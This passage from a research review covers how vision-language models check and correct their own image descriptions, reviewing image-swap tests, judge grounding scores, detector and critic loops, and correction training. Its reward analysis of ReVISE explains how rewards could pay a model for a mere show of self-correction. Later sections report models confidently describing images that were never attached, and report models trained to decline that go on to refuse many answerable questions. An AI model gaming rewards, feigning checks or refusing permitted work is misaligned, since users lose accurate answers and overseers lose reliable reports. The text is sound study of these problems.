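The models did far better when the request to check came from the user. Shi and colleagues kept the old reasoning and the swapped image, but ended the model's answer and added a new user message, "Check the image again and re-examine." The 235B reasoning model then scored 85.4 percent, so it could still read the new image despite the long text.

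To find out why this worked, the researchers tried other additions to the old reasoning. One was an alarming notice about an "image hash mismatch" that called for a new inspection. They also tried adding only the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next, with no message between them.

| Added after the old reasoning | 8B instruct | 8B reasoning | 235B instruct | 235B reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
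| "Let me check", as the model's own words | 46.6 | 36.6 | 61.3 | 34.1 |
| Mismatch notice | 48.4 | 43.3 | 63.1 | 47.8 |
| Turn markers only | 48.6 | 33.3 | 64.0 | 37.9 |
| New user message | 58.2 | 67.5 | 77.9 | 85.4 |

The markers alone had almost no effect, and the notice helped only the reasoning models. A random string of characters reduced accuracy to zero. The recovery therefore seems to need both a new turn and a meaningful request. One plausible reason is that a model that writes "let me check" in the middle of its own answer usually goes on to confirm that answer, whereas a user's request starts a new answer, which naturally begins with working through the problem again.

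### What the attention measurements show

Shi and colleagues put the difference down to attention. For each token t that the model writes, they add up the attention weights on the image tokens and average the sum over the H attention heads of a layer:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{v \in V} A^{(h)}_{t,v}$$

V is the set of image tokens, and $A^{(h)}_{t,v}$ is the weight that head h gives to image token v. In 100 cases, they compared the averages over the 100 tokens before the request and the 100 tokens after it.

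In one layer of the 235B reasoning model, the score for attention to the image rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own "let me check" and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's message. (The figures appear to be percentages of all attention.) The second rise was twice as large but started from a lower level, so the final levels were fairly close. In another layer they were almost identical, at 1.20 and 1.21. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain the gap between 34.1 and 85.4 percent accuracy. The model's own remark also nearly doubled its attention to the image in the first layer, so it isn't quite right to say that the model writes "let me check" without attending more to the image.

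Changing attention directly gives better evidence that it matters. Doubling the attention weights on image tokens after the swap raised the accuracy of the 8B reasoning model from 36.6 to 54.8 percent, and that of the instruct version from 46.6 to 54.5. The reasoning model regained less than half of the accuracy it had lost, and a user message helped it more. Some training methods also reward attention to the image.

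### What carries the old answer forward

Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, looked for the part of the old reasoning that leads a model to repeat its old answer. They tested 16 open models on the same 800 image pairs, and for each model they kept only the pairs where it answered correctly for both images when shown each one separately.

The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4-31B gave the right answer for the current image 88.0 percent of the time despite the old reasoning, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B did so 22.6 percent of the time. When Fan and colleagues replaced the phrase about checking with a neutral continuation on four Qwen3-VL models, the results changed by at most 0.8 points.

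They then divided the old reasoning into the evidence (observations, numbers and deductions), the stated final answer, and everything else, and removed one part at a time. To measure the effect, they compared how probable the model found the two answers:

$$m = \ell(\text{current answer}) - \ell(\text{old answer})$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Removing the evidence raised m by 2.07 on average, which means that the current answer became about eight times as probable per token relative to the old one. Removing the stated answer raised m by only 0.07, or about 8 percent, and removing other text of the same length as the evidence raised it by 0.06.

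The models' actual answers followed the same pattern. Compared with removing other text, removing the evidence raised the share of answers that fitted the current image by 43.8 percentage points, lowered the share that fitted the old image by 62.6 points, and raised the share that fitted neither by the remaining 18.8. Reversing the order of the evidence sentences helped much less, raising the share of current answers by 5.8 points over the original order. So the old answer persists mainly because the model reuses its earlier observations, and hiding the conclusion from a critic would not help much if the critic could still see those observations.

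A model that gives the right answer after the swap may still depend on the old text. To test this, Fan and colleagues took cases in which the model had corrected itself, deleted the evidence from its new reasoning and let it continue with the new image still present. For comparison, they did the same with answers the model had written without the old reasoning. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in the old image's answer.

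| | New evidence kept | New evidence deleted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old reasoning in the input | 9.8 | 69.0 |
| No old reasoning | 1.3 | 7.2 |

After the deletion, the models almost never gave the old answer if the old reasoning was also absent, but they returned to it more than two thirds of the time if that reasoning was present, although they could have read the image again. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model has rechecked the image. The deletion is a harsh test, however, because it leaves the old reasoning as the only complete solution in the text. When the new evidence stayed in place and the same question came up again, the old reasoning raised the share of old answers by only about one percentage point. But it lowered the share of correct answers by 19 points when the model had to use the same quantity in a new calculation.

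Fan and colleagues also tried starting a new turn that could not attend to the old reasoning. Across five Qwen models, the share of answers matching the old image fell from 39.2 to 3.7 percent, and the share matching the current image rose from 35.3 to 53.6 percent. More than 40 percent of the answers then matched neither image, even though the models had solved all of these problems before, so the block may disturb the models in some other way. A version that changed only the prompt brought no reliable gain, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains Shi and colleagues got from a user message on the same image pairs.

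### Whether a model should trust its notes

In ordinary use, nobody swaps the image while a model is working. A person who has measured an angle and written it down usually works from the note, and it seems reasonable for a model to do the same.

Written notes can replace the image if they contain the details the model needs. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked attention to the image tokens at different points while Qwen2.5-VL-32B was counting coloured objects. Blocking lowered accuracy if it came before the model had written down the colours it needed, and had much less effect afterwards. A model that has correctly named the corner with the yellow star still needs the image to count the green objects there, because its answer doesn't mention their colours.

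Osaka and colleagues also found that the block did not affect short, direct answers, as long as the model could attend to the image while it processed the question. An answer can therefore depend on the image even when the model attends to the image very little while answering, which is another reason for caution about the attention scores in VisualSwap.

The swap also makes the notes wrong every time, whereas the notes of a model with 88.8 percent accuracy are mostly right. By the break-even rule, such a model gains from reconsidering its answers only if its fix rate is more than about eight times its break rate. VisualSwap can't measure a break rate, because the old answer is always wrong after the swap. The user message that works so well in VisualSwap resembles the mild request that made Park and Kim's models abandon a fifth of their right answers.

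Still, a self-check is meant to catch wrong notes, which a model can't do if it relies on them regardless. Fan and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence because they repeated their test with no swap. They collected mistakes that four Qwen3-VL models had made on ordinary questions and had the models try again, with or without the faulty reasoning in the input. The table gives the percentage of mistakes corrected.

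| Model | Faulty reasoning kept | Faulty reasoning removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instruct | 34.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 20.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, instruct | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning | 25.6 | 52.0 |

The old text made correction harder for all four models, by 18 to 26 points. A critique-and-refine loop creates a similar situation, so the result supports reading the image before, or separately from, the flawed text, as TIGER and LookBack do. The result does not show how many right answers the models would have lost by starting again.

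None of these experiments tested the self-checks of closed models. VisualSwap has to insert words into the model's own answer, which the companies' interfaces don't allow. Shi and colleagues could test Gemini 3 Flash Preview only with a separate user message, and it scored 86.1 percent after the swap and 88.5 percent without a swap. It remains unknown whether the frontier models of late 2026 look at the image again without a user's request.

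### When a judge's verdict stays the same

Similar tests exist for judges. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, gave judges an image and a written solution with one false claim about it, such as the wrong value for a bar in a chart. They then edited the image to make the claim true, which should change the verdict. Some verdicts change after any alteration at all, so they subtracted the rate of change after a harmless re-encoding of the image:

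$$\text{VGS} = P(\text{change after edit}) - P(\text{change after re-encoding})$$

A judge that ignores the image gets a Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) of zero. A judge also scores zero if it uses the image but fails to register the edit, perhaps because the altered bar is too small to read or because a language prior outweighs it. The score alone can't separate these cases. Khanbayov and Kurban call this problem the perceptibility confound.

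To address this, they run a second test on the unedited image. The judge scores the correct solution and the one with the false claim, and the detection rate is how often the correct one gets the higher score. The two texts are equally plausible without the image, so a judge that ignores the image should score the correct one higher at most half the time. A judge with a clearly higher rate must be using the image, even if its VGS is low.

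The two tests together also give an estimate of how many edits the judge missed. Under the paper's assumptions, the detection rate equals the share of details the judge reads correctly in the original images. The rate of change after the edit equals the share it reads correctly in the edited ones. The difference between them is

$$\text{missed edits} = (\text{detection rate} - \text{VGS}) - P(\text{change after re-encoding})$$

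GPT-4o had an average detection rate of 0.65 and a VGS of 0.43, and about 9 percent of its verdicts changed after re-encoding. It therefore read about 65 percent of the details correctly before the edits and 52 percent after them. This estimate assumes, among other things, that a judge never misreads the original as showing exactly the false value. That assumption fails when a detail has only two possible values, as in two of the four datasets.

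The table shows six of the nine judges.

| Judge | VGS | Detection rate | Missed edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

In six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the VGS was below 0.20 even though the detection rate was above 0.50. An auditor who looked only at the VGS would have wrongly concluded that these judges did not use the image. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every false claim in 22 science questions but had a VGS of zero.

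The remedy can show that a judge isn't ignoring the image, but that judge may still perform poorly. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on only about half of the edits whose details it could otherwise read. The detection rate is the more relevant figure for a critique-and-refine loop, where the image stays the same and the judge has to prefer the more accurate text. On that measure, GPT-4o is mediocre, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 does no better than the most a judge could score without seeing the image.

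The perceptibility confound is a smaller problem for VisualSwap. The models scored about equally well on both images when shown each alone, and a user message was often enough to make them use the new image.

Khanbayov and Kurban also give a reason to distrust tests that blank out the image. A judge that changes many of its verdicts may only be detecting that the image is missing. Four commercial judges changed 77 percent of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57 percent when it was the wrong image. Four open judges showed the reverse, changing 24 percent when the image was blank and 41 percent when it was wrong.

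### Telling success from failure

*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents *GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark that uses simulated scenes, so it needs no edited photographs. The judge sees frames from a simple grid world and decides whether a character has completed its task. For each successful run, a simulator makes one small change and replays the same actions, so that the run fails. A judge that uses the frames should accept the original run and reject the changed one.

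GPT-5.4 accepted 75.0 percent of the successful runs and rejected 50.0 percent of the failed ones, but it judged both runs correctly in only 33.3 percent of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 25.0 percent of the successful runs and rejected 91.7 percent of the failed ones, and it judged both correctly in 25.0 percent of pairs. On a larger set of 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 judged both correctly in 32.2 percent and Claude in 8.8 percent. Tossing a coin for each run would get both right in 25 percent of pairs, so Claude's rejections mostly came from a tendency to answer "failure".

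The same habit can make a judge look reliable. In another test, GPT-5.4 scored perfectly for consistency, giving the same verdicts whether the frames were combined into one picture or given as separate images. But it accepted only 6 percent of the successful runs in either format. A judge in a revision loop could be just as consistent by rejecting every draft.

Much of GPT-5.4's difficulty seems to come from reading the frames. It got both runs right on 46.9 percent of 98 pairs when given images, and on 76.5 percent when Zhang and colleagues described the state of the grid in text. The pictures are small and artificial, and a model that misreads them may still do well with photographs.

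### Answers without a usable image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60 percent of the time on average. With the extra instructions that benchmark tests often include, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

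Models can also answer correctly without the image. On six standard benchmarks, four frontier models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy when the images were removed. Some of this is luck, since a blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. But when Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. The model apparently made better use of clues in the questions when it answered as if it could see the image.

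Visual detail in a critique is poor evidence that the model used the image. Even when the image is present, the output alone doesn't show whether the model ignored it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) infers this by comparing the model's answers with and without the image.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten open models on 1,000 questions, each paired with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. When the image didn't support the question, models without special training answered as if it did 45.0 to 88.2 percent of the time. For example, when asked where the colon was most prominent in a black image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the upper right quadrant. Larger models did this less often. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell from 45.0 percent at 7B to 28.1 percent at 72B.

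The researchers then trained the models to decline such questions, which brought the range down to 2.9–18.1 percent. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave unsupported answers. The figures for the trained model are averages over four training runs.

| Image shown | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |

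All of these rates are probably too high. GPT-5.5 graded the answers, and human labelers agreed with only about 60 percent of its "unsupported" labels. The ranking of the audited models stayed the same.

The training worked least well on wrong images from the same field, such as a different patient's X-ray. A critic has similar difficulty with captions, because a hallucinated object is usually one that could plausibly have been in the picture. Fine-tuning on valid images alone, which gives the model no examples of when to reject a mismatched image, raised the rate of unsupported answers from 44.7 to 96.4 percent on a smaller set of questions.

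Models that decline more often also refuse more questions they should answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 2.6 percent of questions about the right image. After training, it refused 3.5 to 25.0 percent, depending on the run, and one version of InternVL3-8B refused 44.3 percent. The runs with the fewest unsupported answers tended to have the most needless refusals.

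## Checks that use detectors, crops and other outside help

If a model doesn't re-examine the image, outside tools can help check it. An object detector can check whether a boat mentioned in the caption is in the image, an enlarged crop can make a small sign readable, and a separate model can write the critique. These tools also make mistakes, and a loop that relies on their output can turn a correct caption into a false one.

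### A detector answers the questions

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, set the early pattern with a five-step loop:

1. GPT-3.5 reads the caption and lists the main objects in it.
2. GPT-3.5 writes questions about each object, such as whether it is there, how many there are, what colour it is and what it is doing.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for any object a user names, answers the questions about presence and number. BLIP-2, an older question-answering model, answers the rest.
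4. The program turns the answers into plain statements, such as "There is no boat".
5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the caption to agree with the statements and adds the coordinates of each object.

GPT-3.5 rewrites the caption without access to the image, so it depends entirely on the statements. If the detector misses a fork, GPT-3.5 can't detect the error and will probably delete the fork from the caption. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a similar early method in which a language model fact-checks several proposed captions with the same kinds of tool and then writes a single caption.

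Yin and colleagues tested four models on 300 yes-or-no questions from the hardest version of POPE, where the absent objects are ones that often appear in scenes like the one shown. Half of the questions were about objects that were present. The table gives percentages before and after correction.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Present objects recognised before | Present objects recognised after |
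|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA | 73.3 | 80.7 | 84.7 | 77.3 |
| Otter | 66.7 | 83.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 56.3 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 79.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 55.0 | 82.3 | 41.3 | 80.0 |

The models started 18 points apart and finished within about two points of one another, and LLaVA went from first to last, probably because the answers now depended mainly on the detector. GPT-3.5 also received the original question, because some models had replied with emojis or web addresses. It could therefore answer from the detector's statements, whatever the model had written. These scores therefore reflect Grounding DINO's performance more than the effect of correction.

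Correcting LLaVA's answers with the detector also introduced new errors. The number of absent objects marked as present fell from 57 to 24 out of 150, but the number of present objects marked as absent rose from 23 to 34.

Woodpecker did less well on captions when Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*. With captions of up to 64 tokens, it lowered caption-level CHAIR from 26.2 to 24.9 percent. With a limit of 128 tokens, it raised the rate from 55.0 to 57.6 percent, much as it did on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. On yes-or-no questions scored out of 200 for each topic, Woodpecker improved LLaVA-1.5's score for the presence of objects from 173.8 to 187.5. The score for counting rose only from 121.7 to 125.0, and the score for colour stayed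 at 149.2.

### Drawing what the caption describes

Zhang and colleagues' own method, DeGF, uses a generated picture as evidence. The model describes the photograph, and Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text, draws the description. If the description mentions a cat that isn't in the photograph, the drawing will probably show one. The model then writes a new description using both pictures.

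At each step, the model scores every possible next word twice, once with the photograph (f) and once with the drawing (f′). DeGF turns both sets of scores into probabilities and measures how far apart they are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distance is below 0.1, it treats the pictures as agreeing and adds the scores. Otherwise, it subtracts the drawing's score:

$$\text{agreement: } f + 3f' \qquad\qquad \text{disagreement: } 2f - f'$$

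Suppose that "cat" scores 2.0 and "chair" 1.8 with the photograph, but 5.0 and 1.0 with the drawing (made-up figures). With the photograph alone, "cat" is slightly more likely. Doubling each word's photograph score and subtracting its drawing score gives 2 × 2.0 − 5.0 = −1.0 for "cat" and 2 × 1.8 − 1.0 = 2.6 for "chair", so "chair" becomes the more likely word.

The method can't catch an error that carries over into the drawing. If the model mistakes a dog for a fox, the drawing shows a fox, "fox" scores higher in both sets of scores, and adding them makes the false word even more likely. Still, across 1,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5, the less a drawing resembled its photograph, the more hallucinated objects the caption tended to contain (a correlation of −0.63).

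DeGF lowered LLaVA-1.5's caption-level hallucination rate from 26.2 to 18.4 percent with the 64-token limit and from 55.0 to 48.8 percent with the 128-token limit. In the shorter captions, the share of real objects mentioned rose from 58.5 to 62.7 percent, so the model did not improve by mentioning fewer real objects. Its counting score rose from 121.7 to 150.0. With the longer limit, each caption took 13.9 seconds instead of 3.4. On the newer Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Zhao and colleagues found that DeGF lowered the hallucination rate by only one point.

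Some of the improvement may not come from the drawings. The baseline picks each word at random in proportion to its probability. When the two sets of scores are nearly the same, f + 3f′ is close to 4f, and multiplying every score by four makes sampling pick the most likely word far more often. That alone would remove some unlikely words. Consistent with this, adding the scores at every step, even when the pictures disagreed, still lowered the rate to 21.6 percent. But the drawings probably also help, because subtracting at every step lowered the rate to 21.0 percent, while another method that subtracts the scores for a distorted copy of the photograph reached only 24.4 percent.

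### A closer look at part of the image

Cropping can give the model evidence that it would not get by rereading the whole image. Gemma 3 uses one image token for each 56-pixel square, so a sign measuring 224 × 224 pixels gets 16 tokens. If a program crops the image to the sign and enlarges it to 896 × 896 pixels, the sign gets all 256. Fine print that the encoder had averaged away may then become readable. But a crop also removes the surroundings, and a badly placed one leaves out the object in question.

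OpenAI's o3 (2025) and Google's Agentic Vision for Gemini (2026) both crop images during reasoning. Jin, Zhu and colleagues' study includes only one example of o3 zooming, which doesn't show how much accuracy cropping adds. *Think, Look, and Revise* (Cheng, Goel and Bilen, 2026) measures this for two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Earlier tool-using models tended to accept whatever a tool returned. Cheng and colleagues built ReVISE to identify results that don't fit the question. It has four tools: a detector, a zoom, an edge finder and a depth estimator. In one example, the question is about a photo on a wall that shows a dark cave, but the detector selects a different photo. ReVISE rejects the result and searches again with a more exact description.

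The researchers first trained the models on worked examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some, the tool is right and the model confirms its result. In others, the tool is wrong and the model tries again, or the tool fails and the model relies on its own view of the image. Other examples use no tools and show the model confirming a correct first idea or revising a wrong one.

The next training stage was reinforcement learning with two unusual rewards. When the model writes "re-examine", it gains a point if its final answer is right and loses a point if it is wrong. The second reward is for drawing accurate boxes around objects, with a bonus for improving a box between the first and last attempts.

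Both rewards could encourage a show of self-correction. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly, writing "re-examine" adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. This is positive whenever p is above one half, so a model that is usually right gains by writing the word even when nothing needs re-examining. Similarly, under the box reward, a box that overlaps the true one by 0.8 from the start gets 0.8, but a box that improves from 0.2 to 0.8 gets 0.8 plus the 0.6 improvement, or 1.4. This doesn't show that the models exploited the rewards, and the "re-examine" reward did seem to help. Adding it to the basic rewards raised the 3B model's score on MMVP from 62.9 to 67.3 percent.

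The table compares ReVISE with the original 7B model, the same model after ordinary training without tools, and ReVPT, an earlier tool-using model. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary training | ReVPT | ReVISE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CountBench (counting) | 76.5 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting and spatial questions) | 74.4 | 83.3 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| BLINK-HARD (hard perception questions) | 50.0 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
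| BLINK, selected tasks | 80.4 | 75.9 | 73.6 | 75.4 |
| MathVista (diagrams and charts) | 68.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Average of nine tests | 69.2 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 73.2 |

On the 7B model, ReVISE gained four points on average over the original, but ordinary training accounts for about two thirds of that, so tools and checking added at most 1.3 points. On the 3B model, ordinary training added nothing to the average and ReVISE added almost six points, but ReVPT had already added 4.8. Learning to doubt the tools therefore seems to add about one point beyond learning to use them. The largest benefit was in counting, which many of the other loops failed to improve.

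Cheng and colleagues also measured how often the final model repaired failures that tools had caused at an earlier stage of training. This fix rate does not include how often the model rejected a correct tool result, which would be the matching break rate.

### A separate model as critic

A critic can be a second vision-language model instead of a detector. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Critic-V*, trained one from Qwen2-VL-7B. GPT-4o added between one and five false details to correct answers, and three other models wrote critiques of the results. The researchers ranked these critiques with a score from GPT-4o and the Jaccard index, which compares the set of inserted errors G with the set of errors C that the critique lists:

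$$J = \frac{|G \cap C|}{|G \cup C|}$$

If GPT-4o inserted two errors and a critique lists both along with two false complaints, the index J is 2/4. A critique that lists only one of the errors also gets 1/2, so both false complaints and missed errors lower the score. Direct preference optimization then trained the critic to favour the better critiques.

An experiment with Qwen2-VL-7B as the answering model helps show where the improvement comes from. The table gives accuracy in percent. The untrained critic is the same model as the trained critic, but before training. Each critic writes one critique, and then Qwen2-VL-7B answers again.

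| Procedure | MathVista | MMT-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One answer | 61.4 | 60.4 | 80.7 |
| Critic-V's special prompt, no critique | 61.8 | 59.0 | 81.0 |
| Untrained critic | 63.4 | 57.8 | 82.1 |
| Trained critic | 73.2 | 62.0 | 82.8 |

Both critics used about the same amount of computation, and neither was strongly independent of the answering model, since all three began as the same network. Training is therefore the best explanation for the difference. However, accuracy on MMStar fell from 60.7 to 56.2 percent with the trained critic.

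The critic may have learned to answer questions as well as to criticize answers. In both published examples, it states the right answer, such as that the capital of Oregon is Salem, which means it is solving the question again and passing on its solution. The large gain on MathVista fits this explanation, because the training questions included geometry.

The weaker LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 50.7 to 63.5 percent on RealWorldQA with the critic's help, but Qwen2-VL-7B, the model the critic was made from, scores 70.1 percent by itself. It also beats the assisted LLaVA on five of the other six tests where their scores can be compared. A user who has both models would usually get better answers by asking Qwen2-VL-7B directly.

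### Telling a model where it went wrong

In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much detail a critique needs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to mark the false words in an answer, sort them into 12 types of error and explain how to correct them. They used Gemini 3 Pro to prepare the roughly 28,000 training examples by inserting errors into correct answers and marking the errors in wrong ones.

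Training raised the model's F1 score on MHALO, an outside test of marking false words, from 36.9 to 64.0, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 59.3. Human raters gave its explanations 4.6 out of 5 for attention to the image, but only 3.4 for usefulness in making corrections.

In the main experiment, a model revised its output four times with one of four kinds of feedback. The table gives accuracy on 733 questions and the share of AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination, both in percent.

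| Feedback | Qwen3-VL-8B, correct answers | Qwen3-VL-8B, hallucinated descriptions | LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucinated descriptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 68.8 | 54.2 | 33.3 |
| Plain request to correct | 76.8 | 64.4 | 33.3 |
| Errors marked | 77.6 | 53.1 | 30.4 |
| Errors marked and classified | 79.4 | 54.2 | 28.3 |
| Full explanation | 81.2 | 52.9 | 20.5 |

On the questions, the plain request produced about two thirds of the gain from a full explanation. But the request included the statement "Your previous answer to this question was incorrect," so this was not a clean test of self-correction. If the model retried only its wrong answers, the statement gave it information from the answer key, and accuracy could not fall. If it also retried right answers, the statement was false for those.

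The same request raised the hallucination rate of Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions by ten points. The descriptions also covered slightly more of the real objects, so the accusation may have led the model to write more. LLaVA's scores did not change on any of the four AMBER measures, which suggests that it repeated its descriptions. A neutral request would have been a fairer comparison for the trained critic.

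The last two columns give the best evidence on independence. Full explanations cut LLaVA's rate from 33.3 to 20.5 percent with no loss of real objects, but they cut Qwen3-VL-8B's rate by only 1.3 points. The critic is a trained copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, so it probably misreads many of the same images, whereas it is newer and stronger than LLaVA. An outside critic thus seems to help most when it can recognize things in the image that the writer can't, and running it as a separate program doesn't by itself give it that ability.

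Extra computation is harder to rule out as a partial cause. Jin, Huang and colleagues gave each kind of feedback the same number of rounds, but the more detailed kinds also required computation by the critic. Neither they nor the Critic-V researchers compared their feedback with a majority vote using the same amount of computation, although voting usually beat self-selection in Wu and colleagues' tests.

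### A small checker for aerial photographs

A specialised checker can be much smaller than the models it checks. Basak, De and Desarkar (2026), in *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning*, studied drone photographs, where objects are tiny and appear from unusual angles. They trained small models to list the false words in captions, using 4,884 of 6,116 captions in which people had marked those words. The table shows results on the other 1,232.

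| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per caption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always "no errors" | 49.1 | 38.3 | 43.0 | – |
| InternVL3-1B, untrained | 46.8 | 37.3 | 41.5 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.6 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 64.8 | 76.2 | 70.0 | 5.19 |
| InternVL3-1B, trained | 81.1 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B, trained | 82.2 | 76.6 | 79.3 | 0.30 |

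A checker that never flags an error still scores 43 because about half of the captions have no marked errors. With some reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini had almost the same recall as the best trained model. Its precision was weaker, so training mainly taught the small models when not to flag an error. GPT-5.4-mini is a cheap commercial model that was not trained on these captions, so the comparison is little evidence of how the strongest models would do.

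The trained 8B checker correctly passed 90.7 percent of the error-free captions, but when a caption contained several errors, it found all of them only 40 percent of the time.

Another model then edited the captions using the checker's list. Gemma-4-26B lowered caption-level CHAIR from 47.9 to 19.7 percent with the photograph and to 19.5 percent without it. The photograph barely affected this score because deleting a false word is enough to improve it, but it mattered more for the quality of the text. In correcting one caption that called a car a truck, models with the photograph wrote "car" or "white car", while models without it wrote "vehicle" or left a broken phrase, "a parked next to a tree".

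Giving the reviser the photograph can make the score worse. When Basak and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the human-marked errors, its corrected captions had a caption-level rate of 5.8 percent without the photograph and 11.7 percent with it. A reviser with the photograph tends to replace a false word instead of deleting it, and each replacement may be wrong or missing from the dataset's object labels.

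People compared 100 original captions with versions edited by a smaller Gemma model. They judged that 80 of the edited captions contained less hallucination and one contained more. This is encouraging but hard to reconcile with the dataset, since about half of the captions in a random sample should have had no marked errors. Perhaps most of the sampled captions had errors, or the judges noticed some that the original annotators had missed.

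Basak and colleagues argue that the system could run on a drone, since the small models fit into the memory of existing onboard computers and the whole process takes less than a second per image. They estimate this from test-set timings and report no flights. The other results in this section also come from benchmarks, so they don't show how often a checker would fail in daily use or whether users would notice.

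### Measuring instead of guessing

Chest X-ray reports are well suited to outside checking because some of their claims are numbers that a program can compute, such as the distance from the tip of a breathing tube to the point where the windpipe divides. A model can use its language prior to produce a plausible distance without measuring the image.

*FactCheXcker* (2024) uses separate modules to take measurements and corrects the report with their results. The model that wrote the report needs no retraining, and developers can use existing modules or train new ones quickly. In the researchers' evaluations, the system significantly reduced false measurements, made the remaining measurements more precise, and kept the reports readable.

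A computed number still depends on reading the image correctly. Suppose a module places the two points 300 pixels apart and each pixel covers 0.15 millimetres, so the distance is 45 millimetres. If it puts one point 40 pixels too far along the line, the distance is wrong by 6 millimetres, but the sentence in the report looks just as precise. However, a radiologist can display the two points on the X-ray and see that one is in the wrong place, which isn't possible when a model only guesses the distance.

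## Training models to correct themselves

Detectors and separate critics add work every time a model writes something. Training costs a lot once, and it could in principle teach a model to correct its own drafts. But training on images and good answers also improves the first draft, so a higher score after revision may owe little to the revision. Let $A_0$ be the model's score before training, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ its scores on first and revised answers afterwards. The total gain then has two parts:

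$$A_2 - A_0 = (A_1 - A_0) + (A_2 - A_1)$$

Only the gain from a model's first answer to its revised answer is correction. OSCAR and the preference training by He and colleagues were both meant to improve the first answers. The methods below are meant to increase the gain from revision, though that gain can also grow because the first answers got worse.

### Rewarding the edits to a caption

In *SC-Captioner*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for the changes it made between its first and second captions. Their training set has 6,500 COCO images. GPT-4o captioned them, and people removed errors and added missing details until each caption covered at least 80 percent of the objects. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on these captions before reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes a caption, is told the caption "is not very good" and should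 be corrected, and writes another.

A program extracts the objects, attributes and relations from the first, second and human-corrected captions. For each object that the second caption adds or removes, the program finds the most similar object in the human-corrected caption and records the similarity s. An addition scores s − τₐ and a removal scores τᵣ − s, where τₐ and τᵣ are thresholds. Clearly correct changes receive a bonus, and mistakes receive a penalty.

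Suppose the human-corrected caption mentions a man, a dog and a bench. The model's first caption mentions a man, a dog and a frisbee, and its second replaces the frisbee with the bench. In this made-up example, both thresholds are 0.6, the bonus is 1, and the similarity of "frisbee" to its nearest match is 0.2. Adding the bench scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and removing the frisbee scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Two bonuses bring the total to 2.8. Removing the dog would have scored 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, before any penalty. An unchanged caption scores 0.

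The reward affects only the probability of the second caption. Another term keeps the first captions close to what the model wrote before this stage, so training does not directly reinforce bad first captions.

The table shows results for Qwen2-VL-7B on 500 photographs from DOCCI, a collection with long human-written descriptions. Precision is the share of mentioned objects that are in the image, and object recall is measured against the human description. The third row shows, for comparison, the model trained with direct preference optimization to prefer the human-corrected caption to its own revision.

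| Training | Precision, first | Precision, revised | Recall, first | Recall, revised | F1, first | F1, revised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.7 | 83.6 | 56.8 | 56.1 | 66.5 | 65.9 |
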